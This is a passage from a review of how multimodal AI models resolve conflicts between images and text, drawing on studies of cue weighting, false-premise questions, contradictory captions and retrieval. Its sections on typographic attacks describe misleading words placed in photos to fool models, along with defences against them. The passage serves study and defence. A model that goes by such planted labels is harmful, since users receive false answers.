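The columns compare the same answers with different ideal observers. The first observer treats the sentence as a noisy measurement centred on the middle of the interval, as in the formula for vision and touch. The second takes the interval literally, so every position inside it is equally likely and positions outside it are impossible. Two models look almost ideal by the first standard but clearly fall short by the second, so whether a model counts as close to optimal depends on how the experimenter interprets the sentence. The second standard is closer to the ordinary meaning of "between".

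Models gave the image an average weight of 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal was 0.15 to 0.54. An average can't distinguish switching between cues from blending them. A model that copies the text on 70% of trials and reads the image on the other 30% has an average image weight of 0.3, the same as a model that blends the cues at 0.3 every time. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. Some copying is sensible, because a sixth of the sentences gave an exact position, but many models evidently used one source at a time on a large share of trials.

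That seems to conflict with Barua and colleagues' evidence for blending. Both findings can be true, because a model can combine evidence in its probabilities and still produce an answer that matches one source. A midpoint is also easy to produce from a sentence, whereas a compromise between 0.42 and 0.5 takes some calculation.

Some errors favoured the image. With a clean image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image too much weight (0.70). When the researchers removed the ruler, the position became much harder to read, and five of the models practically ignored the image, giving it weights of 0.00 to 0.07 where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20.

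*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) reports a similar test of nine models, some of them proprietary. The models received an image and a text version of the same thing, such as a line drawn in typed characters, and estimated positions, ratios of line lengths and distances through a maze. The researchers blurred only the images. In the line-length task, many models gave the image less weight as the blur increased, as the ideal observer would.

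Being accurate with one source didn't guarantee that a model combined the two sources well. GPT-5 Mini solved the maze task almost perfectly from the text alone but did much worse from the image alone. An ideal observer would have given the image almost no weight, because adding a noisy estimate to a nearly perfect one can only introduce errors, but GPT-5 Mini gave it too much. Measuring only the model's accuracy with text would not have revealed this.

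Llama-4 Maverick did better than the supposedly optimal combination. That combination is optimal only among weighted averages with fixed weights, and only under certain assumptions about the errors, so a model that relies on the image for some stimuli and on the text for others can beat it. Ma and colleagues found that a random forest predicted Maverick's combined answers better than a weighted average did, which fits this explanation but doesn't show what the model was doing.

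### When reliability isn't enough

The prior is the third term in the additive rule, and Barua and colleagues didn't vary it separately from the evidence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* did something close to this with recoloured objects, such as a purple banana. Models had to name the colour of "the banana" or of "the object" in a box, so only the first question mentioned something with a usual colour. On clean images, naming the object lowered the probability of the visible colour by 0.04 to 0.09. As the researchers drained the colour from the photo, the effect grew from 6–12% to 10–36% of the strength of the neutral answer in five of six models. The additive rule predicts a change in this direction, since a fixed prior matters more when the evidence is weak. But the researchers couldn't predict the exact probabilities from each model's prior and evidence. Their predictions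 were off by up to 0.32 even for objects without a usual colour, where the prior should have made no difference.

A source can also be clear and still have little or no influence. The same study tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In one set of ten tasks, every task used the same scene, so only the instruction identified the goal. In another set, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the scene alone identified the goal. The researchers then gave the model an instruction for a different task that was also possible in the scene. The model carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in the first set and 0% to 1% of the time in the second.

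The instructions were equally readable in both sets, but only those in the first had added information during training. A second robot model, π0.5, also obeyed the new instruction on 97% of trials in the first set, but in the second it obeyed on 28% and completed neither task on 42%. How much a model neglects a redundant source therefore also depends on its training.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model rely on a redundant cue. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA with a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using a different colour for each of ten tasks. The square alone identified the task, but when it conflicted with the instruction, the model followed the instruction 92% of the time, about the same as a model that had never seen the squares (93%). The researchers attribute this to the model's existing ability to use instructions, which meant that learning the colours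 would have improved its training performance very little.

### Sound and video

Models that process speech can face a similar conflict between the words and the voice. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes VoxParadox, a benchmark of 2,000 synthetic clips in which, for example, a young adult's voice says "I am an elderly adult". The questions are about the voice, so they have a right answer. Twelve models answered correctly only 6% to 31% of the time and gave the answer suggested by the words 64% of the time.

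Probes of the models' layers pointed to two causes, which correspond roughly to evidence and weight. Encoders trained for speech recognition lose information about pitch and speaker in their deeper layers, so the language model receives weak evidence about the voice. Even where probes can still detect that information, the model's answer follows the words. Under the additive rule, this second problem would be a low weight on the voice, although nobody seems to have fitted weights to these models.

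For video, *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared questions about the picture with questions about the sound. It also tested each source alone by silencing the soundtrack or blacking out the frames. It then tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on mismatched videos, where the sound came from something other than what the picture showed. The table gives the model's accuracy for each half of the sound classes.

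| Question about | Classes | Picture and sound match | Picture and sound conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | First half | 76.3% | 58.1% |
| Picture | Second half | 72.3% | 60.9% |
| Sound | First half | 41.4% | 27.4% |
| Sound | Second half | 61.8% | 24.6% |

A conflicting picture reduced the model's correct answers about the sound by 34% and 60%, while a conflicting sound reduced its correct answers about the picture by 24% and 16%. This difference could reflect a preference for vision, or the model could simply recognise pictures better than sounds. In the matching videos, the model could also have used the picture to answer questions about the sound, so part of the loss on those questions may come from removing that help rather than from the conflict itself.

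Fine-tuning on mismatched videos raised accuracy on conflicting sounds to 53–55%, even for classes absent from the fine-tuning data, so training can change the balance between the sources.

Barua and colleagues also cite *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) as an example of multimodal models favouring vision. The evidence on sound and video thus shows a strong influence from spoken words in some cases and from pictures in others. Both findings are consistent with the clearer source having more influence, but accuracy alone can't distinguish this from a fixed bias.

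### Could markers and content add up in the same way?

The additive rule could in principle apply to markers and content as well. Suppose the question is "What is in the caption?", and let the score be the log-odds of answering from the sentence instead of the photo:

score = w_M × marker evidence + w_C × content evidence + prior

None of the studies above tests this, so it remains a conjecture. The marker swap by Hua and colleagues is evidence against the simplest version, because "Caption:" helped a lot in front of the sentence but had little effect in front of the photo. The rule would need an interaction term to explain that difference, although it didn't need one for the conflicts between images and passages.

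There is also reason to expect a marker and its content to combine differently from a photo and a passage, because the sum assumes that the two sources are independent evidence. That assumption is at least plausible for a photo and a passage from different places. In training, however, a start-of-image token almost always comes with image tokens. Once the model has recognised the image tokens, the marker adds almost no information about the type of input, so counting it in full would count the same evidence twice.

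The robot experiments suggest that training may give a model little reason to use wrapper tokens, as with the coloured squares. Both signs are reliable, but image tokens are already easy to tell from words without the wrappers. That would help explain why putting wrapper tokens around a sentence had so little effect. The comparison is loose, because the robot model saw the squares only during a short fine-tuning run, and wrapper tokens are useful when a prompt contains several images.

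A direct test would first measure each cue separately. Two sentences with different labels would show how much a marker contributes when content can't help, and a photo and a sentence, both without labels, would show how much content contributes alone. Researchers could then gradually weaken each cue, for instance by misspelling "Caption:" or moving the image tokens closer to word embeddings, and check whether the separate measurements predict the model's answers when the cues conflict.

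## False captions, false questions and misleading written labels

A false label can reach the model in the user's question, in accompanying text, or in the photo itself, like the sign reading "horse" around the dog's neck. Being able to tell images from text does little to protect the model. It can correctly classify "This is a photo of a horse" as a caption and still repeat the false claim, and a word on a sign is part of the image.

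### Questions that assume something false

The request "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" presupposes that there are four. If there are three, the model should correct the number. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often three 7-billion-parameter VLMs do so. The researchers first asked each model how many objects a photo showed and kept only the photos it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the photo showed.

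With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count, but they accepted the false number in about 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four objects, they repeated the false number up to 80–90% of the time, and the size of the error made little difference. For example, when the request mentioned 59 cats and the photo showed nine, models described 59.

The models had counted all of these photos correctly, but they may still have been uncertain. On the neutral question, Qwen2-VL gave the true count a high probability for up to four objects, but from five on, more of the probability went to neighbouring numbers. This fits the additive rule, since the photo then provides weaker evidence. But the correlation between these probabilities and accepting the false number was only 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. Uncertainty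 also can't easily explain the 59 cats. A model that can't tell nine cats from ten still has strong evidence against 59, so it seems to be copying the number rather than weighing it against the photo.

### The heads that copy the number

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average, which removes the head's information about the particular prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the false count to the true one. Then they removed the top three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other two models.

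| Answers to misleading requests | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, model intact | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| False number, random heads removed | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| False number, top heads removed | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, model intact | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, top heads removed | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The false number almost disappeared from the answers, while random heads from the same layers had little effect. But the true number didn't always replace it. The share of answers with neither number rose from 6% to 26% in Qwen2-VL, from 12% to 21% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 5% to 19% in Janus-Pro. So some of the improvement consists of answers that avoid the count.

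Seven of the top ten of these heads in LLaVA-OneVision are in the first layer, as are five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL. The two models have different vision encoders but build on the same language model, Qwen2, and they share five of their top ten heads, including the top two. The copying therefore probably comes from the language model rather than from the training that added vision. It also seems to happen at a different stage from the choice that router heads influence. A first-layer head operates before the model has done much to compare the photo with the question, so removing it may stop the false number from reaching later layers rather than improve the choice between sources.

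The heads aren't specific to numbers. The researchers removed the same ones and asked the models to describe things like "the purple banana" when the banana was yellow. Errors fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. These figures count answers that mention no colour as successes, and 10–16% of answers after removal mentioned none.

### Words written in the picture

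The best-known misleading label is a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP recognised the apple as an iPod, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. The example comes from Goh, Olah and colleagues' *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes such errors to units in CLIP that respond to both pictures and writing. One unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI named this use of misleading text a typographic attack.

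VLMs with a CLIP encoder could inherit the problem. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,162 photos of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". They made a clean version of each photo by covering the writing with the note's own colour, and a third version by typing the word onto the clean note. The VLMs had to choose between the object and the written word.

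| Model | Correct, note blank | Correct, handwritten word | Correct, typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
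| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Both LLaVA models receive their images from the encoder in the first row, so a capable language model can evidently identify the object from features that mislead the encoder when used alone. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models reduce the problem. But Gemma 3 did worse at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion, and the 13-billion LLaVA (58.0%) did no better than the 7-billion one. The encoder's training data also matter, since one CLIP design scored from 68% to 92% on the handwritten notes depending on which image-text dataset it was trained on.

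Gemma-3-12B was nearly perfect when Hua and colleagues asked it about a photo or a caption by name, but here it chose the written word for almost half of the photos. These results are compatible because the word on the note reaches the language model as image tokens, between the image wrapper tokens, so the markers and the content both correctly indicate that it is part of the image. Knowing the source of the false word doesn't help the model reject it, since the evidence against it comes from the same image.

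The two-option format probably makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because one option repeats the word on the note and neither lets the model answer "a clock with a note that says taxi".

### The meaning of the word, not its look

A word on a note could mislead a model by cluttering the picture or by being read. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) separated these possibilities by editing the misleading words in 600 images. Averaged over Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, accuracy was 88.9% without the words and 57.1% with them. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the words, or changing the font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Edits that changed or removed the meaning, such as replacing "pen" with "object" or with nonsense characters, raised it to 86.6%. This second group also included deleting the word, which changes the image's appearance as well as the meaning,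 so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of meaning. But the difference is large enough that the models probably go wrong because they read the word.

A word's influence also depends on whether it is relevant to the question. Lu and colleagues replaced the misleading words with others that varied in their relevance to the question and in whether they matched the picture. Irrelevant words had little influence, whether or not they matched the picture. On this larger sample, which left out one of the three original image collections, replacing misleading words with irrelevant ones raised accuracy by only 8.4 and 6.0 percentage points, to nearly the level for clean images. The misleading words had therefore done much less damage there, so the harm from written labels varies a lot between benchmarks.

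QuISE, a defence based on this finding, identifies the words that could affect the answer and makes two copies of the image, each with a different irrelevant word in their place. If the model gives the same valid answer to both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's original answer. Across four models, this corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors that the misleading words had caused, and introduced errors in 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite those words.

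QuISE has to preserve correct answers about real signs. If the question is "What does the sign say?", the two copies should produce different answers, in which case QuISE keeps the original answer. But for "Does the sign say stop?", both copies would produce "no", and QuISE could change a correct "yes" to "no". Another defence, *Dyslexify* (2025), suppresses the parts of CLIP that pass on the influence of written words. It needs no retraining, but it does need access to the encoder's internals.

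All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on a related problem. Each of its 300 images overlays two texts, one in thin, sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People read both texts completely in 96% of the images. The six models usually read the outlined text (80% to 99.7%, depending on model and prompt) but read the shaded text in at most 1% of the images, even when the prompt described both layers. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines vanished, the models read the shaded text 94% to 100% of the time.

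The experiment shows that a model may fail to notice two conflicting labels because it reads only one. It doesn't show how easily a false label misleads these models, since neither text is a false label. The more detailed prompt also had a side effect similar to that of the false counts. When told there were two texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reported an average of 1.99 per image, although it could have returned just one and hardly ever got the second one right. İncidelen and colleagues found that most such second texts were unrelated to the real one.

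### Captions that contradict the photo

Text next to a photo can be false, just as a note inside it can. In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) had a language model change one object or attribute in the captions of everyday photos, such as "snowboarder" to "skier". They then asked the models about the changed detail without hinting at a problem. The four options were the photo's answer, the caption's answer, an answer found in neither, and "Conflicting information – cannot answer", which they counted as correct. In a second test, the models answered in their own words. People checked all 1,289 test items.

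| Model | Reported the conflict, four options | Chose the photo's answer | Chose the caption's answer | Reported the conflict, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.1% | 77.0% | 14.2% | 20.5% |
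| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.2% | 75.4% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1% | 32.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models reported most conflicts, and the others rarely did. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reported fewer conflicts (3.8%) than the 8-billion-parameter version.

The 2025 study by Hua and colleagues also included both LLaVA models, and its probe detected conflicts almost perfectly. Random labels are easier to recognise as wrong than one changed detail, but the contrast still suggests that these models may encode a conflict without reporting it. Asking directly seems to help, as Jia, Du and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* that models could identify conflicts between supplied evidence and their own knowledge when they had to answer yes or no.

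One open model, InstructBLIP, did much better than the rest, choosing the conflict option 63.9% of the time, although a smaller version had been the worst at keeping photo and caption apart in the retrieval task. Every item in this test contains a conflict, so a model that favours the wording of that option would also score well. InstructBLIP's answers when the caption matches the photo would show whether it compares the two.

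### Retrieved evidence

False text can also enter a prompt through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and images and adds them to the prompt as evidence. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) introduced CMC-Bench, which tests four open VLMs on 3,768 items of this kind. In each item, both the image and the text support the correct answer, only one does, or neither does.

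Accuracy was 17 to 46 percentage points lower when the evidence conflicted than when it agreed. Catapang found that models often leaned towards one kind of source instead of reliably picking the correct one. Models that leaned towards text did especially badly when only the image was correct. As with the mismatched videos, part of the drop may come from losing a second correct source rather than from the conflict. Comparing the results with answers from the correct source alone would separate these effects.

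CMC-Bench also distinguishes models that decline to answer from models that invent answers. Qwen3-VL-4B declined in 31.7% of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave unsupported answers in 51.9%. Under a single hallucination score, both behaviours would count as equally bad. Declining is safer, but it is still a failure when one of the sources has the answer.

Jia and colleagues found that ten models mostly kept their original answers when they were then given retrieved evidence with false text. In one example, the question asks which building a picture shows, and the evidence is another photo of the Sydney Opera House with text calling it the White House. The models changed their answers more readily on facts such as a person's year of birth. This makes sense because a photo can show which building it is but not when someone was born. The false text also describes a different photo from the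 one in the question, so it may have been easier for the models to disregard than a caption placed next to the photo itself.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared three remedies in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, using MMMC, a dataset of 20,000 questions based on false premises about photos. For a photo of a dog surfing, the question might be "What color is the ball?", and the model should answer that there is no ball. Other questions give an object the wrong attribute or misstate how two objects relate. The models did worst on questions that misstated relationships.

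The simplest remedy was a one-sentence instruction in the prompt to check whether the image contained the things mentioned. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model to reproduce good answers to 10,000 of the questions. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers to 1,000 questions and received +1 if a judge found the answer consistent with the reference and −1 if not. The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the false assumption.

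| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 57.0 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |

GPT-4o models gave these verdicts. Zhang and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge, but that model had provided the rewards for reinforcement learning, so its verdicts are a less independent check on that training.

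Prompting requires no training, but its effect is unpredictable. It helped Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT, made no difference to GPT-4o and made the small Qwen2-VL much worse. Supervised fine-tuning helped every trained model except InstructBLIP. Reinforcement learning had the lowest error rates throughout, but its results were less stable. InstructBLIP's error rate varied between three runs with a standard deviation of 18 points. During training, its answers suddenly grew to the maximum length and filled with repetition and irrelevant text, and their average quality fell from 1.85 to 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. An incoherent answer may contain no false assumption and still be useless, so the error rate alone would not have revealed this decline.

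LLaVA-NeXT's error rate fell from 63.9% after 2,000 training episodes to 28.5% after 10,000, but only to 25.6% after 100,000.

Training also affected performance on other tasks, and the effect depended heavily on the model. InstructBLIP, which gained the least from training, also lost the most. Its score fell by about half on MMBench, a general benchmark, after supervised fine-tuning, and by about three quarters on AI2D and MM-Vet after reinforcement learning. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5 changed little on most benchmarks, and LLaVA-NeXT improved on a test of other hallucinations.

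### Does the training make models ignore true text?

Training a model to resist false text could also make it disregard correct text. Popordanoska and colleagues checked for this after fine-tuning two weak models on contradictory captions. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of conflicts it reported in its own words rose from 0% to 76.9%, while its accuracy with the original, correct captions fell only from 92.8% to 91.2%. Using about twice as much training data without filtering out poor examples gave worse results on both measures, 51.8% and 88.7%. The other model, mPLUG-Owl, became twice as accurate with correct captions, but mostly because it had often failed to give a usable answer before training.

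The small loss in LLaVA-1.5 is encouraging as far as false alarms go, but it doesn't show that the model still uses the captions. When a caption matches the photo, the photo alone is enough to answer the question, so a model that ignored every caption could still answer correctly.

The MMMC results leave the same gap. All of its test questions contain a false assumption, so a model could lower its error rate by denying whatever the question mentions. Qwen2-VL-7B's stable scores on other benchmarks make it unlikely that the model denies things indiscriminately, but those benchmarks don't measure whether a model accepts new information from a text.

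Removing the heads behind the false counts gives more direct evidence. Without them, only Qwen2-VL got worse at repeating a true sentence about a photo, falling from 100% to 96%. Scores on two broader tests moved by less than two points. But when the request mentioned the correct number of objects, removing the heads lowered the probability LLaVA-OneVision gave to the word for that number by 18%, so the heads seem to pass on true numbers as well as false ones.

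A stricter test would use text that adds something the photo can't show, such as the name of the street in the picture. A trained model that rejects the wrong number of waterlilies but still uses the street name has learned to check text against the photo, while one that also ignores the street name has learned to discount text. Researchers could adapt the FLIP test by Dassen and colleagues for this by changing only the name.

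### When reporting the conflict is the right answer

Robustness means different things in these experiments. The photo of the apple with the "iPod" note shows what the object is, so a robust model names the apple. The question about the missing ball has no direct answer, so the model should correct the assumption that there is a ball. In CLASH, Popordanoska and colleagues treat the photo and the caption as equally valid, so a model should report the disagreement even if it can clearly identify the person as a snowboarder.

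The same reply can therefore count as success in one test and failure in another. GPT-4.1 Mini gave the photo's answer to about 70% of the CLASH questions, and those answers would have been correct if the captions had been sticky notes in the photos. It scored low because it didn't report the conflicts. The false captions misled it in only 12% of cases.

Which response a user needs depends on what the text is for. If someone asks what a photo shows and mistypes a caption, an answer based on the photo is enough, perhaps with a short correction. If a radiology report mentions no fracture and the X-ray shows one, silently choosing either source is dangerous, even if the model chooses correctly. A useful answer reports the findings from both sources. CLASH's "cannot answer" option is a poor template for this, because a doctor would want to know both. CLASH's open version is closer to real use,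 and GPT-4.1 Mini reported about three times as many conflicts there.

### Artificial errors and real ones

SCAM includes each photo with a handwritten false label and a typed imitation, so the two can be compared directly. The VLMs had similar average results on both. But for an average of 220 of the 1,162 photos, exactly one of the two versions misled the model, so results with typed words predict overall accuracy better than they predict which photos will cause errors. Typed words misled CLIP-type models, including the encoder used in LLaVA, more than handwritten ones did. Both kinds of label are also artificial in their content, because people rarely label a clock "taxi". Mistakes in real labels more often involve things that are easy to confuse.

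False captions in experiments also tend to be wrong in exactly one visible detail. Popordanoska and colleagues mention a more realistic case, a radiology report that refers to the wrong patient. Such a report could differ from the scan in many ways, or it could fit the scan well because both patients have the same condition. In the second case, comparing the image and text wouldn't reveal the error, and the model would need the patient's name or records. CLASH uses everyday photos and leaves medical and technical material to later work, so its scores don't show how often GPT-5 would catch such a mistake.

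A scan labelled as the wrong type is closer to a swapped marker than to a false caption. Labelling a CT scan "MRI" misstates the kind of input, not the patient's condition. Hua and colleagues found that content usually outweighed such labels for photos and sentences. That may not hold for scans, because CT and MRI scans are both images and reach the language model through the same encoder. The model would have to recognise the type of scan from its appearance, and a model trained on few scans might follow the label instead.

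Errors are also much rarer in real use than in a benchmark, which makes a warning less reliable. Suppose the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 checks 10,000 captions, of which 100 are false. At the rates measured in CLASH, it would report about 77 of the false captions and answer wrongly for about 870 of the 9,900 correct ones. If all of those wrong answers were false alarms, only 8% of its warnings would be justified. However, the model already made most of these errors before fine-tuning, when it never reported a conflict in the test. If only the 1.6 percentage points of errors added by fine-tuning are false alarms, or about 160 captions, about a third of the warnings would be justified.
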